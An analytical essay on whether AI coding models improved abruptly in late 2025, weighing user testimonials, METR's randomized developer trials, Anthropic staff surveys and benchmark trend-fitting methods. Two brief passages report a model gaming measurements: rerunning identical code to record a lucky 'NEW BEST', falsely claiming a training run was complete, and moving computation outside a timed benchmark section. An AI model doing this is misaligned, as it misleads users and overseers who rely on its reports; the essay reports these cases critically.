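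The claim about games has the best evidence. On 5 August Fable 5 built Willison a game about a raccoon heist that looked right but played badly. Two days later GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a better one, but it was dull after 90 seconds. In September he told an audience that making games fun was still a human skill. He then told Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to make a strategy game much more fun. It spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He had recorded the earlier failures before this success and had publicly taken the opposite view. But Opus 5.5 worked on a different game, with an explicit request for fun and 12 hours to meet it. A fair comparison would give Fable 5 the same game, instruction and time.

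He still cannot decide whether Fable 5.2 is an inflection point. In three weeks he has used it to publish three test versions of one project and five releases of another, many of them fixing problems he had put off for years. He wrote that if it is an inflection point, the key is that it can build any software a user can imagine and clearly describe. But he had said much the same about the previous winter's models. In LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (9 January 2026), he said that agents could now succeed if the user gave them a good enough specification and definition of the goal. He probably had larger programs in mind when he wrote about Fable 5.2 in November than he did in January, but neither statement gives a size, so a forecaster cannot use them to work out how much changed in between.

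### Woolf's standing test

Unlike Willison, Max Woolf (2026), a data scientist who blogs as minimaxir, had a task he had tried on new models for years. He would ask for a word-cloud program in Rust and get something half-finished that further prompting could not fix. With Opus 4.5, he got a version that had all the features he wanted and ran in a web browser. Woolf is also a good witness because he had published his doubts about coding agents in May 2025 and had found Sonnet 4.5 unhelpful for his own data work. He had suspected that Anthropic released Opus 4.5 just before Thanksgiving so that fewer people would notice a disappointing model.

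However, Woolf changed more than the model. His old test was a one-sentence request, and the new one was a long list of requirements followed by rounds of corrections. He had also written a file of standing instructions based on his earlier failures with agents, and he thought such a file might be the main difference between people who get good results and people who don't. He also switched from GitHub Copilot to Claude Code partway through his experiments. He does not report testing Sonnet 4.5 with the same file, requirements and tool, so we can't tell from his results how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.5.

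Woolf's best-known claim is that Opus 4.5 and its successors are "an order of magnitude better" at coding than models released months earlier. He offers this as an impression, and the numbers in his post don't measure it. For example, his agents wrote a version of UMAP, a method for visualising complex data, that ran 9 to 30 times as fast as the standard Python version on his laptop. To compare models rather than programs, he would have needed to ask an older model to write the same program. Some of this work also relied on GPT-5.3-Codex, which he found substantially better than GPT-5.2-Codex, so his enthusiasm in February was partly for models that did not exist in November.

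Other programmers disagree with Woolf about how bad the old models were. In facundoolano's thread *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, on the forum Lobsters, one reader wrote that since early on, almost every model had produced the Rust code he wanted on the first attempt. If both are right, Woolf was probably asking for harder things, which required a more capable model.

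### Holiday projects

In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Gergely Orosz (2026), a former Uber and Microsoft engineer, described using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 over the winter break to work on features he had meant to build for months. He found that the models did well on mid-sized tasks. He released a few hundred lines of code by prompting the models, reviewing what they wrote and running tests, and he released some changes from his phone. He acknowledged that the work was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the important logic.

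Time off can explain why so many people reported good results at once. Suppose 10,000 programmers try a model and 1% get a result worth writing about. If a holiday doubles the number who try it, there will be 200 posts instead of 100, the same increase as if the model were twice as likely to impress them. But free time is a poor explanation for Woolf's word clouds, because he had tried the same idea on models for years and had given the earlier ones extra prompting.

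Holiday projects also exaggerate the lasting benefit. Many programmers have a stock of ideas that were never quite worth the effort. Paul Ford wrote of finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer. When a model crosses a usefulness threshold, these jobs all become worth doing at about the same time. The user then has an extraordinarily productive few weeks, but can clear the backlog only once. Willison's three weeks with Fable 5.2 may be similar, since he was working through problems he had been putting off.

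People who get nothing useful from a new model have less reason to write about it. In the January 2026 post *Ask HN*, terabytest asked readers of the forum Hacker News for evidence that coding agents worked, because the results people reported online were so unlike his own. He wanted the value agents created to outweigh the later repair work, and he wanted code that the person responsible for a system would approve. The post received 454 votes, so many readers probably shared the question. Orosz's few hundred well-tested lines do not answer it, but both accounts can be accurate, because Orosz needed code that passed its tests and terabytest needed code that would be safe to build on.

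In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, Orosz wrote that AI already produced his code faster and with similar results, and that he felt he was losing a skill he had worked hard to acquire. His mixed feelings give him one advantage as a witness, because a wish to praise the tools does not obviously explain his report.

### Borrowed testimony and the wrong month

Readers who saw the claim in several places that winter may have been reading the same few people. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (6 January), Orosz supported his own impression by citing Willison and the software engineer Peter Steinberger. Three days later, LeadDev quoted Orosz, Steinberger and Willison. Together, these articles contain only three first-hand accounts.

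Martin Fowler's note of May 2026 adds little independent evidence. Fowler reported no trial of his own, but quoted Willison's sentence about the invisible line and the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 without realising at the time that they were his last. Fowler also wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in November, when it came out on 11 December. Willison had made the same mistake in January, and a shared mistake usually points to a shared source. LeadDev's article, published within a week of Willison's note, quotes Willison dating the two releases correctly, to November and December.

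The mistake would hardly affect a trend line fitted over several years, but it does affect which model gets the credit. Willison later replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 in his account, while Steinberger called the step from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive". These two experienced programmers disagree about which OpenAI release made the difference, though they may have had different thresholds. Testing the claim requires choosing a pair of models to compare, and "the November models" could mean at least two pairs.

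Orosz (2026), in *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, reported that people at two events that February, his own summit and a 50-person workshop, agreed that the industry was changing faster than before. Fowler and another veteran, Kent Beck, said they had not seen such rapid change in their long careers. The attendees knew the field well, but they had chosen to attend and had been reading and talking to one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

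Better tools and more skilled users are a more serious problem than imitation, because they produce real successes that would have happened without a better model. LeadDev quotes Liz Fong-Jones, a senior engineer at the software company Honeycomb, who credited better tooling and safeguards and said that people had learned to use the models more effectively. Of these accounts, Willison's weekend with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to comparing models with the same user and harness, and he noticed no difference. The test was very small, but it is a reason for caution about how much of the winter's change to credit to Opus 4.5.

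Together, the winter reports make it likely that coding agents crossed a usefulness threshold for many programmers in late 2025. Woolf and Willison had both found the earlier tools inadequate and later relied on the new ones. The reports are much weaker evidence about which release was responsible, and they cannot show whether progress had sped up.

### Strong models that disappointed people

Negative user reports are no more reliable than enthusiastic ones. Many users and commentators called GPT-5 a disappointment when OpenAI released it in August 2025. It scored about 24 points above the original GPT-4 on the ECI, but GPT-4 was more than two years old, and GPT-5 scored only about 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released that April. Someone who had been using o3 might have struggled to notice any improvement, even though it would have been enormous to someone who had last tried GPT-4.

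The product's name encouraged people to expect the larger difference, but many enthusiasts were already using a recent model and saw only the smaller one. The 3-point gain was a little less than the 5 points or so that the recent pace of about 15 points a year would predict for the four months after o3, but the gap is too small to show that progress had slowed. Disappointment based on a comparison with such a recent model was therefore weak evidence of a stall.

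Problems with GPT-5's launch added to the complaints. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model arrived with technical faults, and OpenAI angered users by suddenly withdrawing the older GPT-4o. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had got parts of the launch badly wrong. In September 2026, paying subscribers complained instead that they could not use GPT-6 Astra yet, so their complaints don't help a forecaster judge how capable it was.

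With GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, people disliked the model itself. thezvi wrote that it matched Fable on the ECI but that most of the feedback was negative. He described it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, meaning that it solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted. Every, a company whose team of 30 tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody who tested Astra had switched back to it. The team found that the model's writing had got worse and that it stopped too early when building complete programs.

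In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) described similar complaints from early testers. They said the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments and wrote confusing summaries. One coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

Mathematicians and scientists were among Astra's strongest supporters. One user said it had finished a mathematics project that he had spent two months on with Opus 5.5, and another said it could prove hard results that Opus 5.5 could not. Several people had another model give Astra its instructions so that they never had to deal with it themselves, and one of them said this worked well.

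A more capable model can be less useful if it takes longer to brief and check. In the earlier delegation example, a job took 60 minutes to do alone, 20 minutes to brief and check, and another 90 minutes if the model failed. A model that succeeded 61% of the time saved between 4 and 5 minutes on average. Suppose a new model succeeds 70% of the time but is harder to direct, so briefing and checking take 35 minutes. Delegating the job now takes an average of 2 minutes longer than doing it alone. The extra 15 minutes of briefing and checking would matter little to a mathematician with a problem that would take weeks.

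Some of the early reviews may also have described a slightly different model. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. He has an interest in discounting bad reviews, but a user quoted by thezvi gave his account some independent support. The user found Astra nearly unusable for mathematics at first because it refused his requests, and said an update then made it good. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with.

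A forecaster might have concluded from Every's verdict alone that OpenAI's progress had stalled. Using only the ECI, the same forecaster would have overestimated how quickly people would adopt the model.

### What happened when Anthropic checked

People rarely go back to check whether an excited report was right, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the company did. In the first weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally in February 2026, staff made several specific claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and colleagues had mistaken this for a discovery. In others, the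 full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

These were technical staff with unusually good access to the model and to the people who had worked with it. If they overestimated how much it contributed to their own research, an outside user with a weekend project could easily do the same. Anthropic acknowledges one bias in its check: it followed up only positive claims. It would therefore have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed at first. The company also had a reason to welcome the smaller estimates, because it was arguing that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research.

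Answers to Anthropic's staff surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. Of 18 people surveyed, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as similar numbers had for the previous model.

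In another survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers varied widely and averaged about four times. But they were comparing the model with having no AI, not with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. If the same people would have said three times for Opus 4.6, the new model made them only about a third more productive than Opus 4.6 did. The estimates were also subjective, and timing the work might not confirm them.

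The model's own account of its work can also mislead users. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview had finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one unusually fast run as "NEW BEST". In another session, it reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. The user doubted the claim and asked about it, but a less attentive user might have reported a success.

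### What would make a report stronger

Willison recommends writing down tasks that a model fails at and trying them on later models, a habit he learned from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Dating each entry removes most of the hindsight problem, because the user no longer has to remember how bad the old model was. A user with a list can also test a new model on the day it is released, instead of waiting for weeks of ordinary work to suggest that something has changed.

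A list of tasks that the old model failed can still mislead, because some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose a user has 20 failed tasks, including four that the old model would complete half the time. The old model would complete about two of those four on a second run, so a new model that was no better would appear to be an improvement. The user should therefore rerun the old model on the same day as the new one, with the same prompt, harness and time limit. Woolf's word-cloud test would have been far more informative with one extra run of Sonnet 4.5.

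Giving both models the same tasks also greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. Only tasks where the two models' results differ help tell them apart. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and the new model would win five out of five only one time in 32. Willison could have had fairly strong evidence in a single evening if five of his old impossible tasks had worked on Opus 4.5 and failed again on Sonnet 4.5.

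The list should include some tasks that the old model does well. A list of only the old model's failures can show improvement but not decline, so it would have missed the decline in writing that Every reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. The list should also be kept private, since developers may train later models on tasks that users have published. The examples that Willison asked developers to publish would be useful demonstrations but a poor test, because a developer would choose the ones that made its new model look good.

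Even a good list mostly shows which tasks have become possible. If progress is steady, some should become possible with every release, so a forecaster needs to know how many. Suppose a user keeps a list of 40 unsolved tasks, replacing each solved task with a similarly hard one, and five successive releases, about two months apart, each solve three or four. If the next release solves 12, that suggests a level jump. If the following releases return to three or four, the old pace has resumed, but if they keep solving 12, the pace has probably changed.

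## Experiments that compare model generations

A user who reruns an old model beside a new one still chooses the tasks, writes the instructions and judges the results, usually knowing which model is which. An experiment can remove most of the user's influence on the comparison. Ideally, researchers would fix the tasks in advance, give both models the same harness and the same budget of time and money, and randomly assign which model each participant uses on each task. Graders would not know which model had helped to produce each result.

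Without random assignment, people tend to give their hardest work to the model they trust most. Suppose a team gives routine jobs to an old model, which completes 80% of them, and difficult jobs to a new one, which completes 60%. The team's records would make the old model look better, even if it would have completed only 30% of the difficult jobs. Blind marking also helps, because a marker who has read that a model begins a new era may be more forgiving of its mistakes.

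The harness can greatly affect a model's score, as results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview show. In one test, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Claude Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast in the company's standard harness and 427 times as fast in an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399 times in the standard harness. Comparing that result with Opus 4.6's result in the experimental harness would wrongly rank the older model higher. Luck also plays a part, because these are best results. The still older Opus 4.5 reached 252 times in the standard harness, beating Opus 4.6.

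A fuller experiment would try each model in each harness. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

A user who changed both the model and the harness would see the success rate rise by 35 points. The new harness alone adds 15 points and the new model alone adds 10. The other 10 appear only when the two are used together. Martin Fowler credited the change of late 2025 to Opus 4.5 coupled with Claude Code. Measuring how much of that change came from using them together would require testing the old and new models with both the old and new harnesses.

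### Blind preferences and Elo ratings

The cheapest blind comparison is a preference test. A person sees two answers to the same request, without the models' names, and picks the better one. Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect votes like this from volunteers and turn them into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of comparisons that it wins is

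P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model with a 50-point lead over its predecessor can rank well above it on a leaderboard, yet judges would still prefer the predecessor's answer 43% of the time. Even the well-known gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can look modest by this measure. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a blind test with 5,214 prompts from its users. Judges preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts, which is equivalent to a lead of about 150 points.

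One reason these figures are modest is that many questions are easy, and good answers to an easy question are about equally good. Suppose 85% of requests are easy and judges split evenly on them, but they prefer the new model 98% of the time on the hard 15%. The new model's overall win rate is 57%, which is a rating lead of about 50 points. A model that judges preferred 57% of the time on every kind of request would have the same rating, but it would be far less useful to someone with a hard problem. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to sort the requests by difficulty before the test and report results on the hard ones separately.

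They also need many judgements. A standard statistical test needs about 400 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 57–43 split from an even one. If 15% of the requests are hard, only about 60 of those judgements will cover these requests, which matter most.

Judges may also prefer an answer that fails at the task. Those who cannot run a program or check a proof must rely on how convincing it looks, and length or formatting may sway them. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote worse than its predecessor but finished mathematics that other models could not, so it could easily lose a preference test among general readers and win one among mathematicians. For long jobs, a vote on a single answer is weak evidence of whether the finished work will be sound. Preference tests are best suited to work such as drafting and editing, where the main goal is to please the reader.

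### METR's trials with experienced developers

In a 2025 trial, METR measured working time rather than preferences. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their time by about 20%.

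So a job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 minutes with AI, and the developer remembered it taking about 80. Skilled people judging work they had just done thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This is a strong reason to distrust anyone's estimate of how much AI speeds them up, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons between models, because a person who overrates every model by the same proportion will still rank them correctly. The trial did not test whether people's errors are that consistent.

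In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with the latest tools. It recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The developers again described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
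|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning members of that group | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken alone, neither of the later estimates rules out that AI made no difference. The first two rows differ by more than chance would usually produce if the two estimates were independent. But the ten developers who returned were not a random sample of the original group, and METR found that the developers had become choosier about the tasks they submitted. The new recruits also worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, so the second and third rows may differ for reasons unrelated to experience with AI.

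METR considers the later figures an unreliable measure of the current effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

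Leaving out such jobs could greatly distort the result. A developer might have two of them, plus eight jobs that take five hours each by hand and 5% less time with AI. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial finds a saving of 5%. On all ten, AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half. METR judges that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, but adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

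Other problems made the recorded times hard to compare. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of those tasks. Some said the quality of their finished work differed, for example in how many tests they wrote, so a shorter time can mean that the developer did different work.

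The speed-up also varied among the tasks that developers did submit. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% across the sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected, before the random draw, to be much shorter with AI. The developers could evidently tell to some extent which tasks suited the tools. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, but the highest result among dozens of people is usually partly due to luck.

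METR concludes that developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, with "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer, saying the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", but it repeats that the method has become unreliable. Even a perfect version of the trial would not have measured the difference between model generations, because it compared AI with no AI, developers chose their own tools, and new models came out while it was running. A change between the two trials could reflect better models, better agents such as Claude Code and Codex, more practised users, or different tasks.

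### Does refusing to work without AI show obsolescence?

The refusals that spoiled the estimates are still evidence of how much developers value the tools. These developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing, and that deserves more weight than an enthusiastic post, because anyone can call a tool indispensable without giving anything up. One developer who took part compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

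The refusals are harder to interpret because METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR believes the cut contributed to the refusals, even if higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Someone who would have worked without AI for $150 an hour but not for $50 finds doing so unpleasant but not intolerable. People may also dislike working without AI for reasons other than speed, such as the extra effort. In the first trial, the developers liked the tools enough to believe, wrongly, that they had worked faster with them.

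The larger difficulty is that METR's developers objected to working without any AI, whereas felt obsolescence concerns going back to an earlier model. They might have willingly used a model from the previous spring. METR also connects the change to the spread of coding agents throughout 2025 rather than to one release. The refusals are therefore good evidence that many developers had come to regard programming without AI as obsolete, but poor evidence that any model was obsolete.

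A researcher could measure felt obsolescence directly by asking developers how much they would need to be paid to use last year's model for a week, paying some of them to do it, and then asking them again. If their price fell sharply, most of the loss they had expected would not have occurred.

### Two models on one task

An experiment that compares two models doesn't require anyone to give up AI, so it should drive away fewer enthusiasts. In February METR listed fixed tasks and random assignment of whole participants among the designs it might try next, and in November it combined them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours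 of active working time.

People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Of the studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to the ideal test. It measures a person and a model working together, so the results can reflect the difficulty of using a model that is clever but tiresome to direct, as testers said of GPT-6.2 Astra. Everyone also did the same task, so participants couldn't save the most suitable work for themselves.

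However, the result covers only one task, and METR presents it as an unpolished note that has had less review than its main research. The ratio of the times two groups take can also differ greatly from the gap between their final products. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 20 in eight hours. The Fable 5 group might reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, run out of easy improvements, and finish the day at 19. It would have reached 20 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but its final script would take only 5% less time to run. On a task with more room for improvement, the gap between the two groups' scripts could keep widening until the end of the day.

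Limiting active human time does not limit computing, because agents can keep running while their users rest. If the newer model makes better use of long unattended runs, that is a real advantage, but a customer paying for the computing would want to know how much it costs.

A script's running time is an attractive measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it still needs checking. In its own test of speeding up model training, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had moved the calculation outside the timed part of the program, so that the timed part only looked up the answer. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people review every run that reached the maximum score.

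### Staff polls at Anthropic

AI developers can try models first and poll hundreds of employees about them. Their polls have produced much higher estimates than METR's trials. The roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview was a geometric mean, which suits multiples because it gives very high answers less influence. For answers of 2, 2, 4 and 16, the ordinary average is 6 and the geometric mean is 4. In another Anthropic poll, which wunan discussed on the forum LessWrong, the heaviest AI users' answers had a median of 2x and an ordinary average above 3x, so a minority of high answers must have raised the average.

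According to The Indian Express, METR reported in November that Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as an upper figure, not an average. It adds that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not mean equally faster progress for the whole company.

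A rise from six times to 12 may not mean that the internal model made people twice as productive as Mythos 5 did. Each number depends on an imagined working day without AI, which becomes harder to picture the longer someone has relied on it. AI also changes what work people do. An engineer who uses an agent to make charts in one hour that would take 12 by hand may honestly report a speed-up of 12 times, but the company gains much less than that if the charts would never have been worth 12 hours of anyone's time. Work of this kind is likely to become more common with each model, which would raise the reported speed-ups faster than the value of what staff produce.

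Even accurate answers about individual tasks would overstate overall progress. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated in April that the fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview would make its overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as staff reported. If progress rises as a fixed power of individual uplift, those figures imply that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a 12-fold uplift about 1.6 times.

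Before the larger numbers appeared, METR criticised an earlier survey of this kind in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of Opus 4.6. It objected that the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence and thought the report's own evidence was not enough to establish this.

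The later survey about Mythos Preview also had a small sample. One of the 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. If those 18 were a random sample of the staff, the true share who thought so could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Outsiders also have little evidence against which to check such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic summarised the earlier survey in its report but did not publish the full results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

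thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that the staff reports are "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI having doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. The reports may be more useful for ranking models than for measuring how much they differ. It would be better to ask staff how long last week's work would have taken with the previous model, and much better to take the new model away from a random half of them for a few days.

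### Four insights out of five

Researchers can also have both models work without people on an old problem whose answer has never been published. One outside group that tested Mythos Preview before its release used a machine-learning task whose designers had already solved it by finding five key insights. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

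Neither model is likely to have learned the solution in training, because it was unpublished. The designers considered the rediscovered details genuine insights that require an understanding of algorithms, and saw a significant improvement in how useful the model would be for real research. Anthropic reports an estimate that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. The estimate is based on a trial with people on a simplified version of the task, and nobody timed a person on the full task.

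The score itself is weak evidence. If Mythos Preview's four insights included both of Opus 4.6's, the models differed on only two, and if they were equally good, both differences would favour the newer model a quarter of the time. The insights may also not have been independent, since finding one can make the next easier. Testing the models on a second task of the same kind would add more evidence than analysing this one more closely.

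A severe time limit contributed to Mythos Preview missing the fifth insight, so the result may understate what it could do. It also judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. But the task was unusually favourable to AI, because it had a clear goal and quick feedback and depended little on other people's code or earlier research. Most research projects lack at least some of these advantages, and a gap between two models on a well-defined problem may shrink when choosing the problem is the hard part.

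### The comparison still missing

The results of studies that compare AI with no AI depend heavily on who did the work. In METR's follow-up, the estimate for returning developers was more than four times that for new recruits, although both groups used AI from the same period. If two such studies test different model generations, the difference between their results may therefore be due more to the people than to the models.

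The claims about late 2025 still need an experiment that uses the models programmers were comparing at the time. Participants would work on their own projects in Claude Code, each task would be randomly assigned to Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and other programmers would review the results without knowing which model was used. A second arm could compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in Codex, which would also help settle the disagreement between Willison and Steinberger about which OpenAI release mattered. METR's studies made neither comparison. The control group in the follow-up trial had no AI, and the pilot compared two models from 2026.

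Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with other pairs of models before a forecaster could use it to judge the pace of progress. The 1.8-times speed-up between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is impressive, but any two models released about four months apart might show the same gain. The pilot's design would work for earlier pairs as long as suppliers keep the old models available.

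## Finding breaks in benchmark trends

Benchmark scores already exist for hundreds of models, so an analyst can examine several years of releases without running new experiments. But the scores are further removed from real work than trials like METR's.

The usual method is to put the models on one scale, keep only those that set a record, fit both a straight line and a line with a bend, and see which better predicts later scores. The choices made at each step can create or hide a break.

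### From test scores to a trend line

Models take different tests, so their raw scores cannot share a chart. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves the same problem for pupils who sat different exams. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

P(correct) = σ(a_j [θ_i − b_j])

Here θ_i is the model's ability and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula. The question has two parameters. Its difficulty is b_j, and its discrimination, a_j, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If it is 3, those figures become 95% and 5%, so the question separates the two models almost perfectly.

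The ECI uses this formula but treats each benchmark as a single question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. Treating a benchmark as one question makes it possible to use results without published individual answers. It also makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

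The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. GPT-5's ability is 2.65 on that scale and 150 on the scale of the published ECI.

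Next, the analyst keeps only the models that beat everything released before them. When Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI, it had 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but only 17 points on the frontier. It then fitted a line that can bend once:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

In this formula, t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ and chose the one that gave the smallest squared errors.

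The two parts of this line have to meet, so it cannot show a level jump. In the invented level-jump series from the first section, scores rose by 2 points a quarter except for a rise of 7 in the fourth quarter. Two bent lines fit those six scores equally well, and no other bent line fits them better. One bends in the second quarter, from 2 points a quarter to 3.5, and the other bends in the fifth, from 3.5 to 2. An analyst could therefore report a speed-up or a slowdown, although the underlying pace never changed.

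A line that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as one that can't, so analysts require more than a closer fit. Two standard measures, AIC and BIC, add a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower values are better. For the ECI, allowing a bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a ratio of 1.85.

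To see how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of the frontier. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. So the pace probably rose, but the date is uncertain by more than a year. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

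### Four measures and eight curves

A gradual acceleration can also make a bent line fit better than a straight one. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers compared a wider range of curves on four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line
- a mathematics index, which they built by applying item response theory to individual questions from several tests
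- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the time since the first model, and the curves are ordered roughly from slowest to fastest implied growth.

| Curve | Formula | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Reasoning models can differ in both level and pace |
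| Piecewise line | A straight line, or one with a single bend if BIC favours it | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but less and less quickly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The pace rises in proportion to itself |
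| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The researchers used expanding-window validation to test how well each curve predicted later scores. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its error on the later scores. They then added the next data point, refitted the curve, and repeated this until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to rely mainly on errors over the six months after each cut-off. A curve that bends to follow noise in the earlier data tends to do badly on this test.

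They also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models mattered. One version used only record-setting releases, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of these connected consecutive records with a straight line so that frequent releases would not look like fast progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

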